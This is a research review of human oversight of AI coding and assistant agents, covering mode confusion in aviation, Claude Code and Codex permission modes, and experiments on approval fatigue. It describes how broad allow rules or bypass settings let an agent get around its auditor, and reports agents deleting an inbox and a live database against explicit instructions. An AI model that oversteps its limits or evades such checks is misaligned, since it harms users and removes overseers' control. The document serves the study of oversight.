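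Better explanations and logs may partly solve the problem of fading attention, but explanations can be wrong, and reading them takes attention that the reviewer is already losing. No interface can fix a workplace that expects someone to approve actions for hours on end.

Finally, Mitchell and her co-authors answer people who expect better-aligned agents to need less oversight. They say that no one has yet shown this, and that training on users' preferences has a weakness, because users like fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. They see developers' growing use of AI feedback in place of human feedback as a further loss of human correction. But this change would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, since a tired user's approval would then have less influence on training.

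The support for the parts of this argument varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence | What people were using |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Monitoring erodes skill and awareness | Bainbridge's argument and later experiments | Industrial plants, aircraft and simulators |
| Relying on AI weakens critical thinking | Studies of AI assistance, including brain activity during essay writing | Mostly chatbots and other assistants |
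| People take shortcuts when overseeing agents | A study of experienced developers, and developers' own accounts | Coding agents |
| Weak approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | Inference from research on flattery by chatbots | No direct test |

The closest evidence comes from the developers, who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that their oversight was shallow, but not that months of overseeing agents made it shallower. Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones is weak evidence against such a decline.

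A direct test would give people work with the same kinds of planted error when they start overseeing agents and again several months later, then compare how many they caught. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test, so the claim that people oversee agents poorly has better support than the claim that overseeing agents makes them worse at it. The charity would respond differently to each problem, because a manager whose checking has declined may need rest or practice, while one who could never read a deletion script needs someone else to check it.

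## What is mode confusion, and what causes it?

An alert operator can still do the wrong thing if they are mistaken about which mode the system is in. A mode is a state in which a machine interprets input by a particular set of rules. With Caps Lock on, for example, the "a" key types a capital letter instead of a small one. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about the mode, and a mode error is an action based on that belief. An automation surprise happens when a machine does something its user didn't expect, or doesn't do something they did expect. Someone who hasn't noticed that Caps Lock is on is confused about the mode, makes a mode error by typing a password, and is surprised when the computer rejects it.

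Confusion, error and surprise don't always occur together. A user can be wrong about the mode for hours without doing anything that depends on it. A user who knows the mode can still be surprised by a fault or by a rule they never learned.

### From word processors to cockpits

In 1981, the psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in his classification of human slips. He later explained that designers invite these errors when they make people do something one way in one mode and another way in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that gives the same input different meanings in different modes. The labels "human error" and "machine failure" each leave out one of these causes.

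The early research mostly concerned simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user told them to. Sarter and Woods (1993), in the NASA report *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this research was too narrow for modern airliners. An autopilot may change mode because the pilot commanded it, because the aircraft has reached a target altitude, or because the speed is leaving its safe range. A pilot can therefore lose track of the mode without touching anything, and the resulting error may be a failure to step in. The report includes an early version of their best-known paper on the subject, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), which argues that pilots need "mode awareness", the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

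Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. It had entered "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the autopilot controls speed by lowering or raising the nose. One of the three ways to enter this mode required only dialing a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods think the pilot didn't know the aircraft was within that range, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one on the display. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

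### What pilots know about their modes

Crashes like this are rare, but automation commonly surprises pilots. In a survey by Earl Wiener, about 55% of pilots with more than a year's experience of the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that they didn't understand all the modes and features of its flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route.

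Sarter and Woods asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to describe such surprises in detail. They received 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. Most often, the autopilot had been holding a chosen rate of climb or descent and switched to a different mode because the airspeed had left its target range. The rate could then change sharply. In another 54 reports, which had little to do with modes, the computer rejected pilots' entries because the aircraft were running three slightly different versions of the software. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those who had a problem to report were probably more likely to do so. The counts are therefore better evidence of what kinds of problem exist than of how common they are.

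In a follow-up experiment, 20 airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor as the second pilot. Fourteen had experience flying highly automated airliners, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around situations that the survey and their observations of training sessions had identified as troublesome.

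| Task | Result |
| :-- | :-- |
| Explain how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed the power back up |
| Predict the mode labels during take-off | 5 of 20 expected both of the important labels, and 3 couldn't predict any |
| Explain how to leave approach mode once it has locked on to the landing signals | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
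| Set a lower altitude before engaging approach mode | 8 of 20 forgot, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't descend |
| Activate a mode after entering new targets | 5 of the 6 trainees forgot at least once, as did 2 of the 14 experienced pilots |

Experience clearly helped with the last task, but on most tasks the two groups did about equally well. The pilots also had trouble noticing things that disappeared. When the researchers cut off the signal that guides an aircraft to the runway, the matching marks vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display.

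These results don't show how often mode confusion occurs in normal flight, because the researchers chose difficult situations and based the take-off result on what pilots said they would do. Most pilots handled routine tasks well, which may be why the gaps in their knowledge had gone unnoticed. One told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this."

### How often do pilots check the mode display?

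Airliners show the current modes as short text labels, usually at the top of the main flight display. Pilots select many of the modes on a separate panel, where a button press can look successful even if the mode hasn't engaged. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, describes an eye-tracking experiment on whether pilots look at the labels. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Three times during the flight, the researchers artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice.

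Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported in 2007 that pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. The pilots often didn't check the label after selecting a mode, and often missed mode changes that the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at a label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

Eye tracking can therefore miss confusion in a pilot who looked at the right label. It can also suggest confusion where there is none, because people may know things they haven't looked at (*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*). For example, a pilot might recognise a mode change from the sound of the engines. Researchers need to ask pilots what they know, or watch what they do, as well as track their eyes.

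Nobody can keep up constant checking for long, so the unchecked labels aren't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Mumaw, Billman and Feary, in *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, explain that pilots look where they expect useful information rather than reading every instrument in turn, and usually have a value in mind before they look. This works well until the automation changes mode unexpectedly, because pilots have no reason to look for the change. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that telling pilots to stay vigilant won't solve the problem.

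There is also little agreement on what counts as good checking. Sarter (2024) found in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* that existing guidance mostly describes the desired result, with little on how pilots should divide their attention to achieve it.

### A formal test

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) describes how to find possible confusion before anyone uses a machine. The designer draws the machine as a state diagram, with a circle for each state and an arrow for each event that moves the machine to another state. A second diagram shows the operator's mental model, based on the manual and the display. The designer then starts both diagrams in matching states, runs every possible sequence of events through them together, and looks for points where they disagree.

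A disagreement between the operator's mental model and the system's behavior counts as mode confusion only if it affects the operator's task. The driver of an automatic car can ignore most gear changes, so a mental model that leaves them out is simpler and still good enough.

Suppose an autopilot has two modes, Climb and Hold. In Climb, the aircraft flies up to the altitude set on a dial. When it arrives, the autopilot switches to Hold by itself. In Hold, the aircraft stays at its current altitude, whatever the dial says, until the pilot presses the Climb button. The pilot can also press Hold at any time. Suppose the pilot knows all this except that the autopilot switches to Hold by itself, and thinks it stays in Climb after the aircraft levels off.

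| Event | Actual mode | Mode the pilot believes | What the aircraft does |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Pilot dials 5,000 feet and presses Climb | Climb | Climb | Climbs, as expected |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Hold | Climb | Levels off, as expected |
| Pilot dials 9,000 feet | Hold | Climb | Stays at 5,000 feet, although the pilot expects a climb |
| Pilot presses Climb | Climb | Climb | Climbs, as expected |

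Each diagram has two modes, so there are four possible pairs. Events can lead to Climb–Climb, Hold–Hold, or the mismatch in which the autopilot is in Hold and the pilot believes it is in Climb. No sequence of events leads to the opposite mismatch. The confusion starts when the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet, but the pilot has no sign of it until the dial has no effect, possibly much later. Sarter and Woods saw pilots in training struggle with the same transition on the 737-300, where they had to select a climb mode again after the aircraft levelled off.

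Teaching the pilot about the automatic switch would solve this problem, because the altimeter shows when the aircraft has reached the dialled altitude. But if the autopilot could also switch because of a limit stored only in the computer, even a perfectly trained pilot would need a mode display to tell when it had switched. The test can therefore separate problems that training can solve from those that need a better display.

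Degani and Heymann look for three kinds of problem. The mismatch in the example is an error state. In a blocking state, the machine would respond to a command that is missing from the operator's model. In an augmenting state, the operator's model includes a command that the machine won't respond to. The simulator experiment produced examples of both: seven pilots didn't know any of the ways to leave approach mode, and six thought that pressing the approach button again would work.

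The test's main weakness is that the second diagram describes an ideal operator, who remembers the manual and notices everything on the display. The eye-tracking results show that real pilots don't. Passing the test means that an attentive, well-trained person could follow the mode, which is a minimum requirement. Failing it shows that confusion is possible but not how likely it is.

Real systems also have many more pairs to check. If an airliner had 25 modes and only one could be active at a time, there would already be 625 pairs. In practice, separate modes control the engines, direction and altitude at the same time, so the designer needs a computer to search all the combinations.

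### Three accidents

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. Pilots used one knob to set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. The French investigators thought the crew might have intended an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is roughly 800 feet a minute at approach speed. But the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, so the plane descended at 3,300 feet a minute.

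The crew had little to warn them. The window above the knob showed "−3.3" for the angle and "−33" for the speed, so they had to notice a decimal point or a small mode label to tell them apart. The aircraft also had no ground proximity alarm. But the investigators couldn't establish what the crew believed. They thought the crew might have dialled the wrong value instead, and they couldn't completely rule out a fault in the control panel. Endsley (2000) lists the crash as only a "possible" mode awareness error.

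The evidence about Asiana flight 214 is better, because the pilots survived. The Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three passengers died. The pilot flying believed the automatic throttle would maintain speed. But about a minute and a half before impact, the pilot had selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb, and had responded to the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. Together, these actions put the automatic throttle into a hold mode, in which it left the levers where they were and no longer controlled the speed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed.

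The mode display showed "HOLD", but the crew had no direct indication that automatic speed control had stopped, and the low-speed alert came only seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach and their poor monitoring of airspeed. It added that the complexity of the automation, and inadequate explanations of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, had made a mode error more likely. The falling airspeed was displayed throughout, so unclear mode information can explain only part of the accident.

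On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, the crew lost track of which console controlled the steering. Early on 21 August 2017, near Singapore, the helmsman was having trouble managing both steering and speed, so the captain ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the throttles. During the transfer, the crew unknowingly moved the steering to that console too. The helmsman believed the original console still controlled the steering, found it didn't respond, and reported a steering failure.

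The crew also mistakenly thought the throttles for the two propellers were linked, but when the sailor reduced speed, only the port propeller slowed. This helped turn the ship to port, across the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The ships collided about three minutes after the transfer, and ten sailors died. The touchscreens showed which console had the steering and whether the throttles were linked, but the crew missed this. According to the NTSB, the steering was in a backup mode that allowed one console to take control without the other's agreement. The agency attributed the collision mainly to the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge.

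### What accident reports can't show

Investigators can't tell from accidents how often mode confusion happens without causing harm. The mistake suspected at Strasbourg had happened at least twice before. On approaches to Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, crews intended to descend at a three-degree angle, but the autopilot was holding a vertical speed instead. A ground proximity alarm alerted the Gatwick crew, the San Diego crew noticed the error after about ten seconds, and both aircraft recovered. These incidents are known only because the pilots reported them, and a crew that corrects the mode within a second or two has little reason to file a report.

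Suppose confusion contributes to ten accidents in ten million flights. If crews get confused on one flight in 1,000, then one confused flight in 1,000 ends in an accident. If they get confused on one flight in ten, then one confused flight in 100,000 does. The accident reports would look the same in both cases, but confusion would be a rare and dangerous problem in the first case and a common one that crews nearly always survive in the second.

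The same gap affects statistics about monitoring. Sarter cites a review of 24 crashes in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. In half of them, the crew "did not monitor properly". To estimate how much poor monitoring adds to the risk, researchers would need to know how often it also occurs on safe flights. Experiments such as the one with the altered mode labels can help, since they count every missed change whether or not it does any harm.

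Accident reports are also weak evidence of what people believed. Investigators can recover the mode from a flight recorder, but they have to infer a crew's beliefs from actions, recorded conversation and interviews. By the time investigators interview survivors, the survivors know which mode the system was in and what happened next.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

Drivers now face a similar problem with far less training than pilots. A partly automated car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the assistance stops. In a 2019 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, showed 80 participants videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Half of the participants had first been given a short introduction to the dashboard symbols.

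Most people without the introduction struggled to tell when the steering assistance was temporarily inactive. Many who had the introduction could tell, but often couldn't explain why the assistance had stopped. The experiment measured how well people understood a display they were already looking at, so drivers who are watching the road may do worse. But drivers can also feel the car stop steering, which people watching a video can't.

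In a study published in 2017, Endsley recorded six months of driving in a Tesla Model S. The problems included mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. A record of one car can't show how common these problems are, and car displays have changed since both studies. Still, the findings suggest that people can have trouble with modes even when a system has only a few.

### The conditions that recur

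The same five conditions appear repeatedly in the experiments and accidents:

- The system has many modes. People learn the ones they use every day and may never learn the others.
- The machine changes mode by itself. The operator has no action of their own to remember, and may have no reason to check the display.
- One command has different effects in different modes, as with the altitude dial at Bangalore and the descent knob at Strasbourg.
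- Feedback is weak. The only sign of the mode may be a short label, a decimal point or a mark that has disappeared.
- The consequences come late. An autopilot can fly correctly for a long time in a mode the pilot didn't intend, and by then the pilot may have forgotten the action that caused it.

The collision of the John S. McCain suggests that mode confusion can also arise when more than one person can change the mode. Sarter and Woods had warned that this makes a system harder to follow, especially if one person can make a change without the others' consent.

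Nobody has measured how much each condition contributes, and most of the evidence comes from cases where researchers or investigators were looking for confusion. Mode confusion also doesn't require all of the conditions. In the autopilot example, two modes and one automatic transition were enough. A system with few modes, such as an AI agent that switches between working alone and asking for approval, can therefore still confuse the person overseeing it.

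## Do the modes of today's AI agents confuse their users?

The coding agents Claude Code and Codex each have several modes and meet several of the conditions under which pilots lose track of an autopilot's mode. But there seems to be no published experiment on how often people mistake an AI agent's mode, so the evidence comes from the products' rules, a few incidents and users' complaints.

### The modes of Claude Code

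Anthropic's documentation lists six permission modes:

| Mode | What runs without a permission prompt |
| :-- | :-- |
| Manual | Reading files, and anything the user has allowed in advance |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands in the working folder |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, while edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything, though an auditor checks most shell commands and network operations |
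| Don't ask | Whatever Manual mode would run without asking, while Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no auditor |

In a terminal, the user presses Shift+Tab to move to the next mode, and a status bar shows the current one, such as "auto mode on". The cycle runs from auto to Manual, accept edits, plan and back to auto. Bypass joins the cycle only if the user made it available when starting the session, in which case the user passes through it when going from plan to auto.

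Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code as a research preview that developers had to switch on (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August 2026 it became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Later versions made it the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended still start in Manual mode.

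A developer who typed the same command in July and September could therefore get two different modes. Claude Code shows a notice of the change once, at the top of the first affected session. Users who had chosen another default keep it, though they may see one prompt about switching.

Some of the names could also mislead users. Manual mode is still named "default" in settings files, although it is no longer the default. A user could easily take "don't ask" to mean that the agent should go ahead without asking, but it makes Claude Code refuse anything it would otherwise have asked about. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, the label "Accept edits" means Manual mode in sessions on the company's servers, because edits there never need approval.

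### The settings of Codex

Codex once had a single dial with three presets, called suggest, auto-edit and full-auto, according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026). It now has separate settings, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes:

- The sandbox mode limits what Codex can touch. It can be read-only, the current workspace, or full access.
- The approval policy determines when Codex asks. It can ask before any command outside a trusted set ("untrusted"), only when it needs to leave the sandbox ("on-request"), or "never".
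- The reviewer setting determines whether the user or an auditor answers.

The auditor can review requests in place of the user under "on-request" but not under "untrusted", and under "never" there is nothing to review. That makes four workable pairs of policy and reviewer for each of the three sandboxes, or twelve combinations. Users can also write custom policies that submit some kinds of request for approval and refuse others.

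The effect of one Codex setting depends on the others. When approvals are set to "never", a read-only sandbox limits Codex to reading files, while full access lets it change anything on the computer without asking. Someone who remembers only the approval setting doesn't know which of these their agent can do.

The mode Codex recommends at the start also depends on the folder. If the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, Codex recommends a preset called Auto. Under Auto, it works freely in the workspace and asks before going further. In other folders, it recommends read-only mode.

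"Auto" means different things in Codex and Claude Code. By default, the user answers Codex's requests, while an auditor reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. This difference could matter to quite a few people, since the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used an average of about 1.7 AI assistants each.

### The same action in different modes

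Claude Code's modes don't form a ladder from cautious to permissive. Suppose the charity's agent runs in Claude Code, and the manager once told it to allow all Python commands because the prompts were annoying. Five of its actions would then turn out like this:

| Action | Manual | Accept edits | Auto | Bypass |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Read a donor file | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the summary document | Asks | Runs | Runs | Runs |
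| Delete a file in the working folder | Asks | Runs | Auditor checks | Runs |
| Run a Python script | Runs | Runs | Auditor checks | Runs |
| Email a donor | Asks | Asks | Auditor checks | Runs |

A rule that allows every Python script would let the agent get around the auditor, because a script can do almost anything. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it. A manager with such a rule who gets nervous in auto mode and switches to Manual for closer control would instead remove the only check on the script that deletes duplicates. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules were this broad.

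Accept edits mode can mislead users in a similar way, because it also covers commands that delete and move files. It lets the agent delete a donor file that the auditor might have protected, even though it sounds more cautious than auto mode.

### How the mode changes

Most changes of mode follow something the user did, but the user may not have meant to change the mode.

| Event in Claude Code | What happens to the mode |
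| :-- | :-- |
| The auditor blocks too many actions | Auto mode pauses and permission prompts return |
| The user approves the action in such a prompt | Auto mode resumes |
| The user answers a shell prompt with "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | The session moves to auto |
| The user approves a plan | The session leaves plan mode for whichever mode the chosen answer names |
| An administrator turns auto mode off | Running sessions leave auto mode |
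| Auto mode is unavailable at the start | The session starts in Manual |

Suppose the auditor blocks three of the agent's emails in a row and Claude Code goes back to asking the manager. The manager approves the next email and expects to see the one after it. But the approval also resumes auto mode, so the auditor now handles the remaining emails. Degani and Heymann's formal test would flag this as an error state.

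Shift+Tab also has two functions during planning. It normally leaves plan mode, but if the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan, so a user who wants to leave plan mode may start the edits instead.

Claude Code's plan mode bans edits, but the software doesn't enforce the ban in every session, and users can't tell this from the mode's name. In an interactive terminal session where bypass is available, Claude Code still instructs the agent not to edit but doesn't block edits the agent attempts, even if the user never turns bypass on. According to figures Anthropic published in August, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so sessions with this exception were common. How many of them ever used plan mode is unknown.

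Other people can affect the mode too. A developer might put "auto" in a shared project's settings. Claude Code ignores that value, but under the documented rules it uses the built-in default instead of the user's personal setting. A colleague who had chosen Manual for every session would therefore start in auto.

The display can also show the wrong mode. Users can follow a session on their computer from a phone, but according to Anthropic's earlier documentation, such a session never reports bypass mode to the phone. If someone switches to bypass at the keyboard, the phone keeps showing the previous mode. Before a fix in version 2.1.202, some of these sessions didn't report their mode at all. The error affected only the label, and prompts still followed the real mode, but a person away from the keyboard relies on the label.

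Modes may cause less trouble in today's agents than in a cockpit. Claude Code shows its mode in ordinary words, and after a plan, the option to switch to bypass mode is labeled as such in capital letters. Some surprises are also harmless, such as when prompts unexpectedly return. But the clearest sign of auto mode during work is that prompts stop appearing, and an absence is easy to miss, as it was for Sarter and Woods's pilots.

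Even a user who has studied the rules may be out of date. For the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) checked the product's documentation in August and again 81 days later, when the version number had risen by 81. The handbook lists 21 widely repeated claims about Claude Code that were wrong, incomplete or the reverse of the truth. One concerns helper agents. A user can give a helper a stricter mode, but the main agent's mode overrides it when the main agent is in accept edits, auto or bypass mode.

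### Modes that exist only in words

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. The researcher had asked for supervised mode, but only through an instruction to the model. Yan concludes that such an instruction isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. The brief account doesn't establish whether the model disregarded the instruction or had lost track of it.

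*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a similar case, in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit freeze. Soldani thinks the most persistent error in current practice is believing that an instruction in a project file constrains an agent.

The charity's manager could try to prevent unread emails in several ways, which differ in what enforces the limit:

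- The manager can tell the agent to ask before sending. This works only if the model complies.
- In auto mode, the auditor also reads that instruction and treats it as a reason to block, even if the agent thinks the condition has been met. But the auditor takes it from the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.
- The manager can write a rule that makes the harness ask before any email or refuse to send it. Anthropic recommends a rule that refuses when the user needs a hard guarantee. Such rules match particular tools or commands, so the agent might still find another way to send an email.
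- The manager can remove the email tool. The agent then has nothing to call, provided that no other tool can send email.

The first two are requests, although an auditor backs up the second, and the last two are limits in the software. A manager who types "ask me before every email from now on" may get a promise in reply, but the request doesn't change Claude Code's permission mode. If the session is in bypass mode, only the model's compliance keeps unapproved emails from reaching the donors.

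This also explains why a mistake about plan mode could be serious. An agent that forgets it is planning can't do much harm when Claude Code enforces the ban on edits, but when bypass is available, the ban is only an instruction and the agent could make edits anyway.

### Agents that lose track of the mode

The agent can get the mode wrong too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes this problem in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The early design gave the agent tools for entering and leaving plan mode. Sometimes the agent failed to leave, and the session stayed read-only until a person stepped in.

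The new design, which Bui described in March 2026, removed that mode from the main agent and gave planning to a helper with tools for reading but not writing. The main agent can no longer get stuck in a planning state, and the software doesn't need to block edits from the helper because the helper can't request any. Bui doesn't report how often the old design failed. The failure was fairly safe, since a stuck agent could read but not change anything.

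A mode can also affect how an agent behaves within its permissions. Claude Code's auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. When the manager switches from Manual mode to auto mode, the agent may stop asking "Are these two donors the same person?" as well as showing fewer permission prompts. That question was not part of the permission system, so the manager has little reason to expect the agent to stop asking it.

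### What users report

The largest collection of complaints comes from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, and found 6,623 accounts of agents handling delegated work in ways their users didn't expect. Three of their 23 categories come closest to a disagreement about the mode:

| What the agent did | Accounts |
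| :-- | --: |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 |
| Stepped outside the role the user gave it | 52 |

One user had wanted recommendations only, but the agent began rewriting the content. Together these categories make up about 6% of the accounts.

That figure doesn't measure how often users are wrong about the mode. Someone who forgot that an agent was in auto mode would write much the same complaint as someone whose agent ignored a rule. Mittal and colleagues classified what agents did, so they had no category for a mistaken user. The proportions also don't reliably show how common each failure is. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the ranking had almost no correlation with the Reddit counts (0.03).

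Asking people directly whether a mode has ever confused them might not work much better, because they can't report confusion they never noticed. Only 36 of those 73 users could recall a specific failure before they saw examples, and they tended to rate the most severe failures as the hardest to notice.

Studies of what users understand give some indirect evidence that agents' modes confuse them. After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners and found that people generally understand an agent through what they can see and review, such as its output and logs, and are less clear about what it does behind the scenes. But the study was about actions and permission requests, and a user can misunderstand an agent's actions while knowing which mode it is in.

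Even specialists may have to guess how an agent's permissions work. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined the permission settings of five commercial agents. They could see that Claude and Codex asked for approval by default, but had to infer from the agents' behaviour that an auditor was sometimes also reviewing actions.

### An experiment that would measure it

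Researchers could test for mode confusion directly by adapting Yan's study, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Yan measured which actions they blocked, whether the required work got done, and how much time and how many prompts it took. To test mode awareness, researchers would pause the day at several points, hide the screen, and ask participants which actions would now run without their approval.

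For each action on a list, participants would say whether the agent would proceed unchecked, send the action to an auditor, wait for their approval or be refused. The researchers would then compare the answers with what the software would do. In a version based on Claude Code, the table of five actions would be the answer key. For example, participants in Manual mode who expected the agent to wait for their approval before running the Python script would be wrong if they had already allowed all Python commands.

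Some pauses should come just after the participant changes the mode directly, and others just after the software changes it or the participant changes it by approving something. If participants do well in the first case and badly in the others, they are failing to notice mode changes. Half of the participants could answer with the status bar visible and half with it hidden. Mistakes made with the bar visible probably come from misunderstanding the mode's rules, while mistakes that appear only when it is hidden suggest that participants have lost track of which mode they are in.

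The researchers should also count the two kinds of error separately. Someone who expects a prompt that won't come may let a harmful email go out, while someone who wrongly expects the agent to carry on may return after lunch to find it waiting. A group could score 80% overall while being right about every harmless action and usually wrong about emails.

The questions at each pause remind people to check the mode, so answers from the first pause would be the most reliable. The researchers would need enough participants to compare those answers alone. They would also need to let people work for an hour or more before the first pause, since a mode chosen two minutes ago is easy to remember.

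## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when asked to approve its actions?

An operator who knows that an agent is in supervised mode can still approve a harmful action. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people stop such actions. People stopped about one in seven in one experiment and about three in five in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from what the participants expected to see.

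### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the larger experiment when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

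The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's auditor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the auditor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the auditor allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Auditor blocked | Auditor allowed | Total |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
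| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the auditor would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). That is little more than half a percentage point above the auditor alone, and the gain requires a person to answer every prompt.

The testers caught fewer of the auditor's misses than their overall catch rate would predict. At that rate, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the auditor missed, but they refused 6. The difference is larger than chance would normally produce. Perhaps the same commands tend to look acceptable to both the auditor and people.

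A designer could instead let the auditor raise the alarm and the person decide. A dangerous command then stops only if both object, which happened 137 times (13%). This figure is probably too low, because the testers saw no alarm, and a warning might have made them look harder. Still, it shows how much a good auditor's catch rate can fall when a distracted person makes the final decision. Claude Code mostly avoids this problem by returning a blocked action to the agent instead of asking the user.

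### What happens after fifty prompts

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The auditor's refusal rate didn't change as sessions went on.

This looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention because they have to approve so much. A tester who has seen fifty harmless prompts may be tired, as the word "fatigue" suggests, but also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Participants in the older monitoring experiments relaxed within about twenty minutes, apparently for the same reason. A break would relieve tiredness but wouldn't change what people have learned to expect.

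The fall may also be partly because testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so the group that reached fifty could have included more careless testers from the start. Random timing wouldn't fully remove this problem if it was based on clock time rather than the number of prompts.

Other features of the design probably made people look worse than they would be in their own work. The code was unfamiliar and belonged to strangers, so testers were less likely to recognise a command as out of place and had less reason to care about the damage. Each tester also saw only one planted command. The experiment is therefore informative about average performance but shows almost nothing about how much testers differ, and it couldn't identify a minority who were consistently careful. It's also unclear how well the testers could read commands, because Anthropic calls them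 professional testers in its text but paid developers in a chart caption, which Willison quotes.

Anthropic makes the auditor that did so well, and the company was explaining a decision to rely on it. Willison found the result about people easy to believe, but pointed out that an auditor with an 89% catch rate still misses 11%.

Some evidence from real work is consistent with this. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, but they had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

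### A simulated day with an assistant

The people in Yan's study, 113 participants without software backgrounds, are more like the charity's manager. The simulated day consisted of email, travel and errands, and eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Every participant saw the same plain descriptions of these actions, but the permission system varied:

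- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people worked with a model that let some actions through and asked about the rest.
- 35 people began by writing their own rules. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

| | Approving every action | Model decides what to ask | Users' own rules |
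| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The mistakes in the middle column came from people's approvals, not the model's judgement. The model prompted people about all seven overreach actions, and they approved 46% of those prompts. Yan set the model's decisions before the study, so everyone in the group got the same ten prompts.

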